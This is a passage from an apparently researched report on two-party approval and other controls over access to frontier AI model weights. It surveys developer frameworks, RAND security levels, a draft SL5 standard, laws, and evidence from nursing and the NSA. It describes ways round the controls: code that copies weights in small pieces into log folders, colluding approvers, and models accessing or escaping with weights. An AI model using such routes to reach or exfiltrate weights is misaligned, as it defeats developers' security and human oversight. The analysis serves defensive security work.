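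Employees may be the most likely to notice that approvals have become a formality. The policy lets them report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and requires quarterly updates to the board on the reports. A lapse in two-party control would be harder to report than a missed deadline, because the employee would have to argue that a control named in another document had become less robust.

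### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* also describes requiring "multi-party approval" for access to storage that contains model weights. An internal service named AccessManager sends access requests to approvers chosen under company policy, and permission to use sensitive resources expires after a set time. OpenAI's reasons included the risks of unauthorized access by its own staff and of compromised employee accounts. The phrase "multi-party approval" leaves it unclear whether one approver is enough or several people have to agree to each request.

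OpenAI's blog post describes a practice, and by late 2026 it was more than two years old. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, where a commitment would be expected, OpenAI committed to having sufficient security controls for models that reach its "High" level of capability. The framework's more detailed list of controls, which includes giving people only the access their work requires, was illustrative. The blog post therefore remains the strongest public evidence for OpenAI's second approver.

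OpenAI says it had connected GPT-4 to AccessManager so that the model could suggest a narrower role than an employee might otherwise request. People checked the suggestions, and a person still made the decision.

Google DeepMind came close to requiring a second approver in its Frontier Safety Framework, then moved away from specifying controls. The first version, from May 2024, set out ascending security levels. One level would change the company's tools so that people outside the core research team couldn't access raw weights unilaterally, with exceptions for business need. The core team kept its access at that level, so the rule didn't protect against the people who worked most closely with the models.

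In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its own security levels with RAND's and recommended one for each dangerous capability, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The September 2025 version kept this approach. Readers now have to check what RAND expects at each level to learn whether it includes a second approver. The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind has argued that their value depends on other developers adopting similar protection. The framework treats models that might undermine human control as a danger to monitor, but it doesn't cover models that request access to weights.

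### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who can access the weights. Companies revise these documents often, so the descriptions here apply only to the versions named.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to a model with critical risk to a small number of experts. Meta also adds protections against hacking and theft, but only where these are technically feasible and commercially practicable. Microsoft's framework from the same month gives examples of security requirements for high-risk models, including restricting access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expected to need hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, which are a form of egress limit.

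Also in February 2025, Amazon described its current practice of requiring engineers and data scientists to belong to the right permission group and log in with a hardware token from a company-managed device before working with model systems or data. These conditions resemble the steps in Anthropic's process that come before a request goes to an approver. In its August 2025 framework, xAI instead stated an outcome, which was security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

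Outsiders can compare only the published wording, which does not show that these four companies let people access model weights alone. A developer may have a strict approval rule and not publish it, for the same reason that Anthropic redacts its exceptions.

| Developer and document | What it requires or describes for weights | Kind of statement | Whom it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
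| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | ASL-3 protections, without naming two-party control | Commitment to equally or more robust measures | People and AI systems, in its monitoring plans | Executives; yearly outside review of procedure |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report (May 2025) | Two-party control | Report of practice | Any employee | Outside auditors and security testers, for the program as a whole |
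| OpenAI, infrastructure post (June 2024) | Multi-party approval | Report of practice | Staff | Internal and outside security testers |
| Google DeepMind, framework (September 2025) | A RAND level for each capability | Recommendation | Defined by attacker, not by user | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, framework (February 2025) | Access for a few experts at critical risk | Commitment, where practicable | Experts | Company leadership |
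| Microsoft, framework (February 2025) | Access for selected teams | Example | Research, safety and security teams | Internal audit and board |
| Amazon, framework (February 2025) | Permission groups and hardware tokens | Report of practice | Engineers and data scientists | Senior executives |
| xAI, framework (August 2025) | Protection against non-state thieves | Report of practice | Defined by attacker, not by user | Internal risk owners |

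When these documents identify the people who use the weights, they mostly do so by job or employment, with terms such as "any employee" or "engineers and data scientists". These terms don't easily cover an AI agent with a machine identity. A developer could still apply its rule to agents, but the published wording doesn't require it to.

### How outside raters scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published rating. It comes from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, and assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it records a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

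Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The raters calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting practices that its competitors had already put in writing.

The raters class protection of the weights as a containment measure, their term for security controls that keep a model from being stolen or escaping by its own actions. They grouped containment measures with safeguards against misuse and positive evidence of safety as "risk treatment", for which the median score was 21% and the imaginary best company scored 54%. These scores cover the whole group, so they don't measure how well any company controls access to its weights, but they suggest that vague wording about safeguards is normal across the industry. Stelling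 and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions.

The results on oversight are more directly useful, because a second-approver rule depends on people checking that approvals happen. The median company scored 20% for risk governance, compared with 75% for a hypothetical best company, the widest gap in the study. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure, and the only other companies to mention a similar role were G42, Cohere and Microsoft, which each scored 25%.

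A low score is weak evidence about a company's actual security. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgment. Because they rated frameworks, OpenAI probably got little credit for an approval rule it described in a blog post. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% applies to an earlier policy.

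The raters did notice changes like the one Anthropic made to its insider footnote. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and without a changelog, an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens the commitment without good reason. Anthropic keeps a changelog, so outsiders can read and dispute its reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders. The study also found safeguards against loss of control over AI systems "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with most companies describing research directions instead of safeguards. A rule requiring approval before an AI agent can access the weights would be one such safeguard.

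## What do security standards and laws require?

In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security levels by number, so readers have to look up what each level contains to learn whether the framework calls for a second approver. RAND (2024) defined the five levels by the attackers each one should stop. After interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, it also listed the minimum measures a developer would need at each level. RAND cautions that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It set up no certification process, so a developer's claim to be at SL3 is its own assessment.

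| Level | Attackers it should stop | First rules involving a second person | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None | No number set |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None for access to weights | No number set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval of sensitive code and of copies | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A waiting period in which others can object | Four |
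| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone | Eight |

### Where the second approver enters RAND's scale

A developer can reach SL2 without a second approver. SL2 allows the whole development team to have access to sensitive assets if its members log in with hardware keys and the system records what they do. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

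Insiders become a concern at SL3, and the experts' estimates help explain why. They estimated the chance that a single attacker would succeed with each method against a single target. They gave attackers at SL2 at most a 20% chance of bribing an employee or otherwise winning one over. They gave the criminal syndicates and industrial spies at SL3 a 60 to 80% chance, and the most capable states more than 80%. The estimates for extortion were the same. These are rough averages of opinion, and nobody has measured the real rates, but the jump between SL2 and SL3 is large enough that a plan for SL3 can't assume every employee is loyal.

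RAND lists multi-party authorization among its access controls for SL3, but applies it only to updates to sensitive code, which at least two people must approve. Sensitive code includes any code that can reach the weights and any code or settings that affect the system's security. RAND calls it critical that nobody can get around this rule, whether by using a "force submit" feature, editing the files directly or exploiting an existing flaw. The rule therefore excludes the emergency override that many ordinary code-review systems give administrators.

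A separate entry covers deliberate copying of the full weights by a developer, for example to set up a new data center. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each instance of copying. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance, all of which stay inside the access control system.

RAND says that no one may have standing access and that security staff must review any sensitive action before it happens, even if this causes a significant delay. Access to the weights counts as sensitive, so a second person reviews the request, although RAND doesn't say that two people must approve an engineer's session on a weight server. A reviewer from the security team is probably better than a coworker who shares the requester's deadline. But RAND doesn't specify who may refuse a request, so two developers could both claim SL3 in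 good faith while only one of them requires a formal second approval for each session.

### What approval lets an engineer do

At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access to the weights file for authorized users, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. The engineer with the garbled server would have to work through one of three kinds of interface, even with everyone's approval.

One kind of interface offers only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A customer-facing service can take in text and return text. For researchers who retrain a model, RAND proposes functions that pass numbers forward through the model and pass corrections back without revealing the weights. Certification takes some care, because even if a function returns only one weight at a time, someone can call it billions of times and reassemble the model. Researchers could also extract the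 weights by running the model with a scoring formula they chose and studying the scores.

Another kind lets people run any code but limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1% of the size of the weights per year, and says approved researchers could each get a monthly quota of one gigabyte. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte model would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND warns that this is too optimistic because a thief could copy a compressed version or only part of the model. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which would reduce the time to a little over eight years at most.

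An output cap of this sort resists collusion better than an approval rule does. If a requester and an approver conspire, the approval rule fails at once, whereas two researchers who pool their quotas only cut the eight years to four. But the quotas also have to be small enough in total. RAND gives 50 as an example limit on the number of accounts with quotas. If all 50 used their full gigabyte, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. The two illustrative limits are compatible only for a model of 60 terabytes or more, so a developer that adopted both for a smaller model would have to cut the quotas.

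The last option is a room where engineers may do anything they want with the weights on computers that have no outside connections, while guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving. The protection then depends on how little a person can carry out in memory or on paper. This option is expensive and hard to extend to many people, but it suits the most open-ended research. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings meet none of the three conditions, because they give the user the full weights. Reaching SL3 would therefore require rebuilding some tools that researchers use every day.

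### How many people should have access?

RAND sets a different limit for each kind of access at SL3, and rightly sets the lowest for copying, the most dangerous. Up to 100 people may run arbitrary code with capped output, up to 50 may work in an isolated room, and up to 20 may make copies. If each person has the invented 1% chance of being compromised used earlier, a group of 100 contains at least two compromised people about 26% of the time, and a group of 20 about 1.7% of the time.

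The experts disagreed about these numbers more than about most things. Some strongly asserted that the weights can't be secure unless a developer sharply cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's limits fall between these positions. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, because a person who can't read or copy the weights adds much less risk than one who can. This seems right for the 100 people with capped output if the caps work, but the experts disagreed about that too. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm normal work.

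The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details at SL3. Above SL3, their views ranged from a belief that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to a belief that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and company culture. Requiring a second approver for routine work does some of the same harm, though RAND didn't report a separate vote on it.

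### Delay, supervision and independent layers

At SL4, RAND begins to plan for two people failing at once. A change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and final approval, so that several people can see it and block it. The delay is meant to counter an attacker who takes over several employees' devices and uses them to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The software would accept both approvals as genuine, but the real owners of the accounts would have a working day to notice.

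The rule for entering the protected area is also stricter. Guards and digital systems must ensure that nobody can enter, alone or in a pair, without further approval or validation. RAND wants hardware-protected logs that nobody can edit. It also wants a reliability program for people with direct access, modeled on the US military's program for nuclear weapons staff. Employees should know how to report a suspected senior company official to an outside body, such as the FBI.

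SL5 adds physical supervision, so no one, however trusted, may interact with the system unless other trusted people are present. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month across all routes. Nobody can recover a lost key, so the data is lost with it. This policy rules out the break-glass account that most companies keep, and RAND accepts that the service may stay down as a result. RAND also recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and people who handle sensitive material, the only listed measure that would have helped the guards at the Brink's-Mat warehouse.

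RAND describes an alternative for SL5 that depends much less on approvers. The developer would lock the weights inside tamper-proof hardware that can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing the weights. A group of employees acting together could then do no more than one employee alone. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no such device, and many design questions were open. Someone would still have to load the weights into the hardware, which RAND proposes doing inside the isolated network.

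The requirement for two, four and eight independent layers also limits how much a developer can rely on approvals. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold when all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the system's security. By this definition, two approvers who use the same program don't count as two layers, since an intruder who controls the program defeats both. Adding a third or fourth approver to the same workflow would therefore bring a developer no closer to SL4. An approval program and a cable physically limited to a very low data rate would be much more likely to count as two layers.

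### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists a draft technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes among the planned results. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026 and expect to revise it significantly. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but add that the people they name don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

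The draft consists of additions to NIST's catalogue and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff. It adopts NIST's dual authorization control, with instructions for developers to focus on operations involving covered models (those a developer has decided need SL5 protection) and on the cryptographic keys that protect those models. As in NIST's original, the developer lists the operations that require dual authorization.

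#### Custodians

The main addition is that every dual authorization for a weight operation must include at least one custodian, someone from the highest of five vetting tiers. Two researchers from a lower tier can't approve each other's requests, however senior they are.

The tiers, called SenL-1 to SenL-5, are based on how close a job is to the protected models. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. In the top two tiers, it also interviews candidates and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Obligations also increase with the tier. Employees at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and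 custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

The wording leaves gaps that a careful developer would want to close. Thiergart and colleagues say that a custodian must "participate", but not whether the custodian makes the request or approves it. If a custodian makes the request, the approver might be a less experienced colleague from a lower tier, who may find it hard to refuse. The standard also doesn't require rotation, beyond NIST's advice to consider it.

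The draft allows developers to enforce the rule either by splitting a key or by using an approval workflow, and it doesn't recommend one over the other. This is surprising for a standard meant to defend against the most capable states, which would probably target the workflow's administrator.

#### Two people in the room

The draft requires all equipment on the protected network, including terminals in remote offices, to be inside hardened areas called Red Zones. These areas require two-person integrity, meaning that two authorized people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must stay with anyone else, including vendors and employees one tier below, and the company logs what the visitor does. Entrances have pairs of interlocking doors to prevent anyone from following a colleague in.

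If a zone operates around the clock and both people present must be custodians, as the wording suggests, the developer has to cover 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs per zone before holidays and illness. A developer with four zones would need at least 34 custodians. That would nearly fill an access list in the low tens, the size some experts wanted, before any researchers were added. But being in the room doesn't have to include permission to handle the weights, so a developer could divide custodians into those who watch and those who authorize.

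The draft also rules out much of what an approver might otherwise allow inside the weight enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to protected weights. It bans interactive coding there, so the engineer investigating garbled text would have to write her diagnostic program elsewhere and have it tested and cryptographically signed before sending it in. An approver could examine the finished program, which is easier to judge than a promise about what someone will type over the next two hours.

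Thiergart and colleagues want developers to set the hardware limit on the enclave's outgoing connection low enough to prevent theft of the weights even when nobody detects the attempt. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, so the second person can watch someone carry the drive out of the building.

### Can private vetting suffice?

Thiergart and colleagues list this among the draft's main open questions. They describe their tiers as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance program, and they doubt that this will be enough. A developer might need the government's help through classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or new legislation. Each would give the government more influence over who may work on the most advanced models, a drawback that the draft doesn't discuss.

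A second authorizer compensates for some bad hires. But the same company vets both people using the same limited sources, so a spy who passes with a cover story has a fair chance of having a colleague who did the same. RAND's experts gave the most capable states a better than 80% chance of placing their own candidate inside a target organization. They didn't estimate the chance of placing two, or of placing one and recruiting another, which one would need to know to judge how much the custodian rule achieves against such a state.

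Some smaller open questions could also weaken the personnel rules. The draft doesn't settle how to apply an equivalent screening standard to employees who aren't US citizens or who work abroad, which affects a large share of AI researchers. It also questions whether companies can monitor staff as closely as the plan assumes in states with strong privacy laws, such as California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters.

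The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the Red Zones, whereas a government body certifies the government facilities that the draft models them on. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. A single officer under pressure to open a new data center could approve a zone that isn't ready, the same weakness as in a workflow with one administrator.

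### The European Union's duty to protect models

Following RAND and the SL5 draft is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models passed some time ago. It doesn't specify which controls are adequate. The preamble mentions securing the weights and using digital and physical access controls, but the choice of measures depends on the circumstances and the risks.

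The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They also promise to adopt the measures in an appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives.

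Much of the appendix resembles a shorter SL3. Signatories should authorize only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, and review those authorizations at least every six months. They should harden the interfaces to the weights, for instance by limiting output rates, and restrict how many people can use any interface they haven't hardened. They should also run background checks on people who have access or could reasonably get it. The Code calls for multi-factor authentication, which still lets one engineer proceed alone, but it doesn't mention multi-party approval.

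A second approver would be a natural way for a signatory to meet the insider objective, but background checks, short access lists and hardened interfaces together might also satisfy the Code. The Code also asks for independent outside security reviews. A reviewer would compare the developer's controls with the objectives in the appendix, so the lack of a second approver wouldn't by itself be a failure. Signatories describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office in more detail than they have to publish, so the regulator may know how a developer approves access when the public doesn't.

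### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its fullest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't specify which controls to use or mention approval by a second person.

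A company must follow the framework it publishes, however, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer writes two-party control into its California framework, the state can enforce a practice that the developer could previously have dropped without consequences. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of enforcement also gives the developer's lawyers a motive to keep the description general, because "We restrict access to authorized personnel" is much harder to violate than "two employees approve every session".

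SB 53 lets companies redact details to protect their security if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Companies must describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require an independent audit, so no outsider has to sample the access logs for missing approvals. The law does protect certain employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations.

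Under the law's reporting rule, unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. If a requester and an approver conspired to sell a copy to a foreign buyer who kept it secret, without causing death or injury, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to the state under that definition, even after discovering it.

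New York's legislature passed a broader rule in the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill treated theft of the weights, or unauthorized access to them, as a reportable incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also required reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. Because the bill required this outcome without specifying the controls, a court would have had to decide whether protections that let one employee act alone were reasonable.

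Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It doesn't mention multi-party approval, but financial regulators have long worked with rules requiring two people to release a payment, and they might well ask a developer why its weights have less protection.

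## How much does a second approver protect against people, and what does it leave open?

No developer has published a trial of multi-party authorization on model weights, so outsiders don't know how often an approver stops a bad request. The best measurements of a second check come from hospitals. For decades, many of them have required a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them to a patient.

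Nurses double-check medication in two ways. In an independent check, both nurses work out the drug and the dose without telling each other the answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, perhaps by holding up a syringe and asking whether it contains five milligrams of morphine. An approver at an AI developer normally starts from the requester's written justification, so approving weight access is a primed check by design.

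### What the hospital studies found

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The hospital required an independent second check for 3,563 of those doses and had a detailed written policy for doing it. The observers saw 36 independent checks, 1% of the required number, and 3,296 primed checks. For the other 231 doses, the nurses did an incomplete check or none.

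A reviewer who didn't know which doses had had a second check looked for errors, counting departures from preparation instructions and hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without. The researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards and still found no significant benefit. But few doses lacked a second check, and the margin of error runs from a cut of about a third in the odds of an error to a modest increase.

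Thirty-six independent checks were too few to show whether independence helps. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested independent checks in a simulation, but compared them with checks by a single nurse, not by a primed pair. In 41 two-hour sessions with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and each pair used both single checking and independent double checking. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent pairs caught 77.7%.

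The gain was limited to nurses with at least five years' experience, whose rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among newer nurses, pairs caught 67.0% and single nurses 73.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Newer nurses also did worse as the first checker in a pair than alone. The researchers saw this as social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task.

Primed checks brought no measurable benefit on real wards, and independent checks brought a moderate one in simulation. The gap between these results doesn't measure the value of independence, because the Sydney team counted errors nurses made and the trial counted errors they caught. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one, partly because most studies hadn't recorded whether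 the checks were independent.

A second checker catches some errors much more often than others. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulated emergency. According to an evidence summary by the patient safety organization ECRI, *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, every double-checking pair noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Only 33% of the pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but checking the dose takes a calculation. Similarly, an approver may be good at noticing that a request names the wrong server, but much worse at noticing that a plausible debugging session has no real fault behind it.

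Nurses are looking for honest mistakes, which were common on those wards. A thief words his request so that it will pass, and an approver may go for years without seeing a malicious one. Both differences suggest that approvers would catch a smaller share of bad requests than nurses do of errors. But an approver can expose a stolen account by phoning the requester to ask whether she sent the request. Knowing that a colleague will see the request may also deter some employees from trying to steal the weights, an effect the hospital studies can't measure.

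The 0.01% risk calculated earlier assumes that the requester and the approver each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised, and that an honest approver refuses every bad request. If inattention leads an honest approver to let one bad request in five through, roughly the rate at which the independent pairs missed errors, the risk is about 0.2%. The second approver then reduces the risk by a factor of about five instead of 100. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from honest approvers who aren't paying attention, so better vetting of approvers would hardly reduce it.

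### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had the same kind of access in certain areas (The Washington Times, 2013). He also said that no red flags went up during the theft (Rappler).

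Alexander responded with a two-person rule. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that the NSA considered requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present whenever anyone accessed highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. The agency had about 15,000 sites to convert. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security expert Schneier (2013) called the rule "effective, if expensive" and thought the NSA could use it while working out what it really had to do about insiders.

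Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven reforms that auditors considered higher risk, out of the 40 that the NSA had begun after the leaks. The auditors judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective.

The two-person rule for data centers was one of the partial successes. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to the rooms, but the auditors saw unlocked server racks inside at three of the four sites they visited. They also found that the NSA provided too little oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms. The agency also lacked guidance on managing keys.

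The three failures concerned the people with the most power. The NSA hadn't fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users, and hadn't effectively reduced the number of those users or the number of people authorized to move data on removable media. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found no effective reduction in privileged users as a whole.

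The audit is good evidence that a two-person rule is hard to carry out, even for an agency with a strong motive and Congress watching. The auditors measured progress on the reforms, so the audit doesn't show how many thefts the rule prevents. An AI developer also has an easier job in one respect, because it can keep a few very large files in a few places, while the NSA had to protect millions of small documents across thousands of sites.

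### The Google engineer

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is closer to the AI industry. According to the US Department of Justice's March 2024 indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

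The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, not model weights, so a second approver for weight access would have had nothing to approve. Ding's method of pasting into a notes program also wouldn't work on a file of a terabyte or more. But the case does show that an employee with ordinary access may steal valuable AI technology over many months using office software.

Prosecutors also alleged that a coworker scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. A colleague who would do that as a favor may also approve a routine-looking request without asking many questions.

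### Approvers who sign without reading

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the required second check "performative at best." Nurses got the second signature through primed checks, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. An approver who gets a fifth request in a week from the same engineer, for the same server, will probably also see little reason to repeat the full check.

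The check can fail even when both people carry it out. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing that it was wrong.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons nurses skip checks or do them superficially, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. Each nurse may also rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

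A developer can improve the check by making the approver do something specific. ECRI describes a study in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a plain checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. The approval software could make the approver look up the fault in the company's incident records before the "approve" button works. This would make the check partly independent, because the approver would have information that the requester didn't supply.

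The developer can also plant false requests and count how many its approvers refuse. This would measure its own catch rate, which is much better than using one from hospitals. Approvers who expect tests also have a reason to stay alert. Zhao and colleagues found reports that continuing feedback and audits improve adherence, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

Requiring fewer checks may also make the remaining ones better. When the Sydney nurses chose to do a check that the rules didn't require, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 without a check, though they may have chosen the cases where a check was most useful. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article against mandatory double-checking, cites an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after a hospital dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and found no increase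 in errors. An AI developer shouldn't drop its rule on that evidence, because even a careless approver is an obstacle to someone who has stolen a single account. But the developer could stop requiring approval for trivial actions.

### Collusion and coercion

Anthropic considered coercion of employees, among other physical attacks, when it designed its ASL-3 security. With a second approver, attackers need to work out which two people to target and coerce or recruit both.

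One reader of Schneier's post doubted that a two-person rule would work for system administrators, because they would spend hours side by side and come to trust each other, whereas launch officers only turn their keys together for a moment. The reader suggested rotating staff every few months and having other administrators monitor the work remotely.

Picking approvers at random makes collusion harder. It also helps against coercion, because a gang holding an engineer at gunpoint doesn't know who else to threaten. Having the approver work in another city helps too. The company could give everyone a duress code, a second PIN that seems to work normally but alerts the security team. For exports, the company could add a waiting period, as RAND proposes for changes to sensitive code.

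None of this stops two employees who agree to steal the weights together and wait until the system pairs them. The company has to guard against them by limiting what people can do after approval.

### Administrators, executives and exceptions

The NSA's trouble reducing its number of privileged users suggests that AI developers will also struggle to shrink the group of administrators who can bypass the approval software. Many of these administrators got their access to fix something that had broken, and their managers fear the next outage more than a theft. A developer can require a second approval for the administrators' own actions and send the logs to a system the administrators don't control.

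Executives are harder to restrain because they have authority over people. A chief executive may have no account on the weight servers and still be able to order an administrator to change a setting, or replace an approver who refuses. Software can't prevent this, but a company could require that changes to the approval rule also have the consent of someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an independent board member. This would delay an honest executive by a day or two, which seems acceptable.

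Exceptions usually begin more innocently. For instance, an old backup program can't handle the approval step, so the security team exempts it until someone rewrites it, but the rewrite never happens. Anthropic planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses, and wanted better metrics to show whether staff resolve them on time. The metrics may well matter more than the planned reduction. The DoD Office of Inspector General blamed the NSA's three failures on the lack of a strategy for carrying out the reforms and measuring whether they were complete. A developer can give each exception a named owner and an expiry date, after which the exempted program loses its access unless two people renew the exception.

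### Access that nobody requests

The machines that run and train models read the weights all day without a human request, so two-party control doesn't apply to those reads. Anyone who can change the software on those machines may be able to access the weights without making a request.

A researcher with permission to run training jobs could add ten lines of code that copy the weights, in small pieces, to the folder where jobs normally leave their logs. His job has to load the weights anyway, so he would not need to open a session on a weight server, and the approval system would not contact a second person.

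RAND's rule that two people must approve any code that can reach the weights would cover the researcher's ten lines, and the machines can be set to run only programs with a valid signature. These controls work well for the software that serves customers, which changes through an orderly release process, but badly for research code, which may change dozens of times a day. Controlling where a research job may write its output, and how much it may write, is more practical.

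A developer may also give outside evaluators access to its model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes safety tests that range from sending a model questions to full access to its weights, and calls the security risks "poorly mapped." If the evaluators work on the developer's machines, the developer can apply the same approvals and output limits to them as to its staff.

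### Staff at the cloud companies

Anthropic's models run partly in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its 2025 security standard, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against "corporate espionage teams". Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that using these data centers put Anthropic in breach of that standard. In his view, if a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies supported a theft, that company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights.

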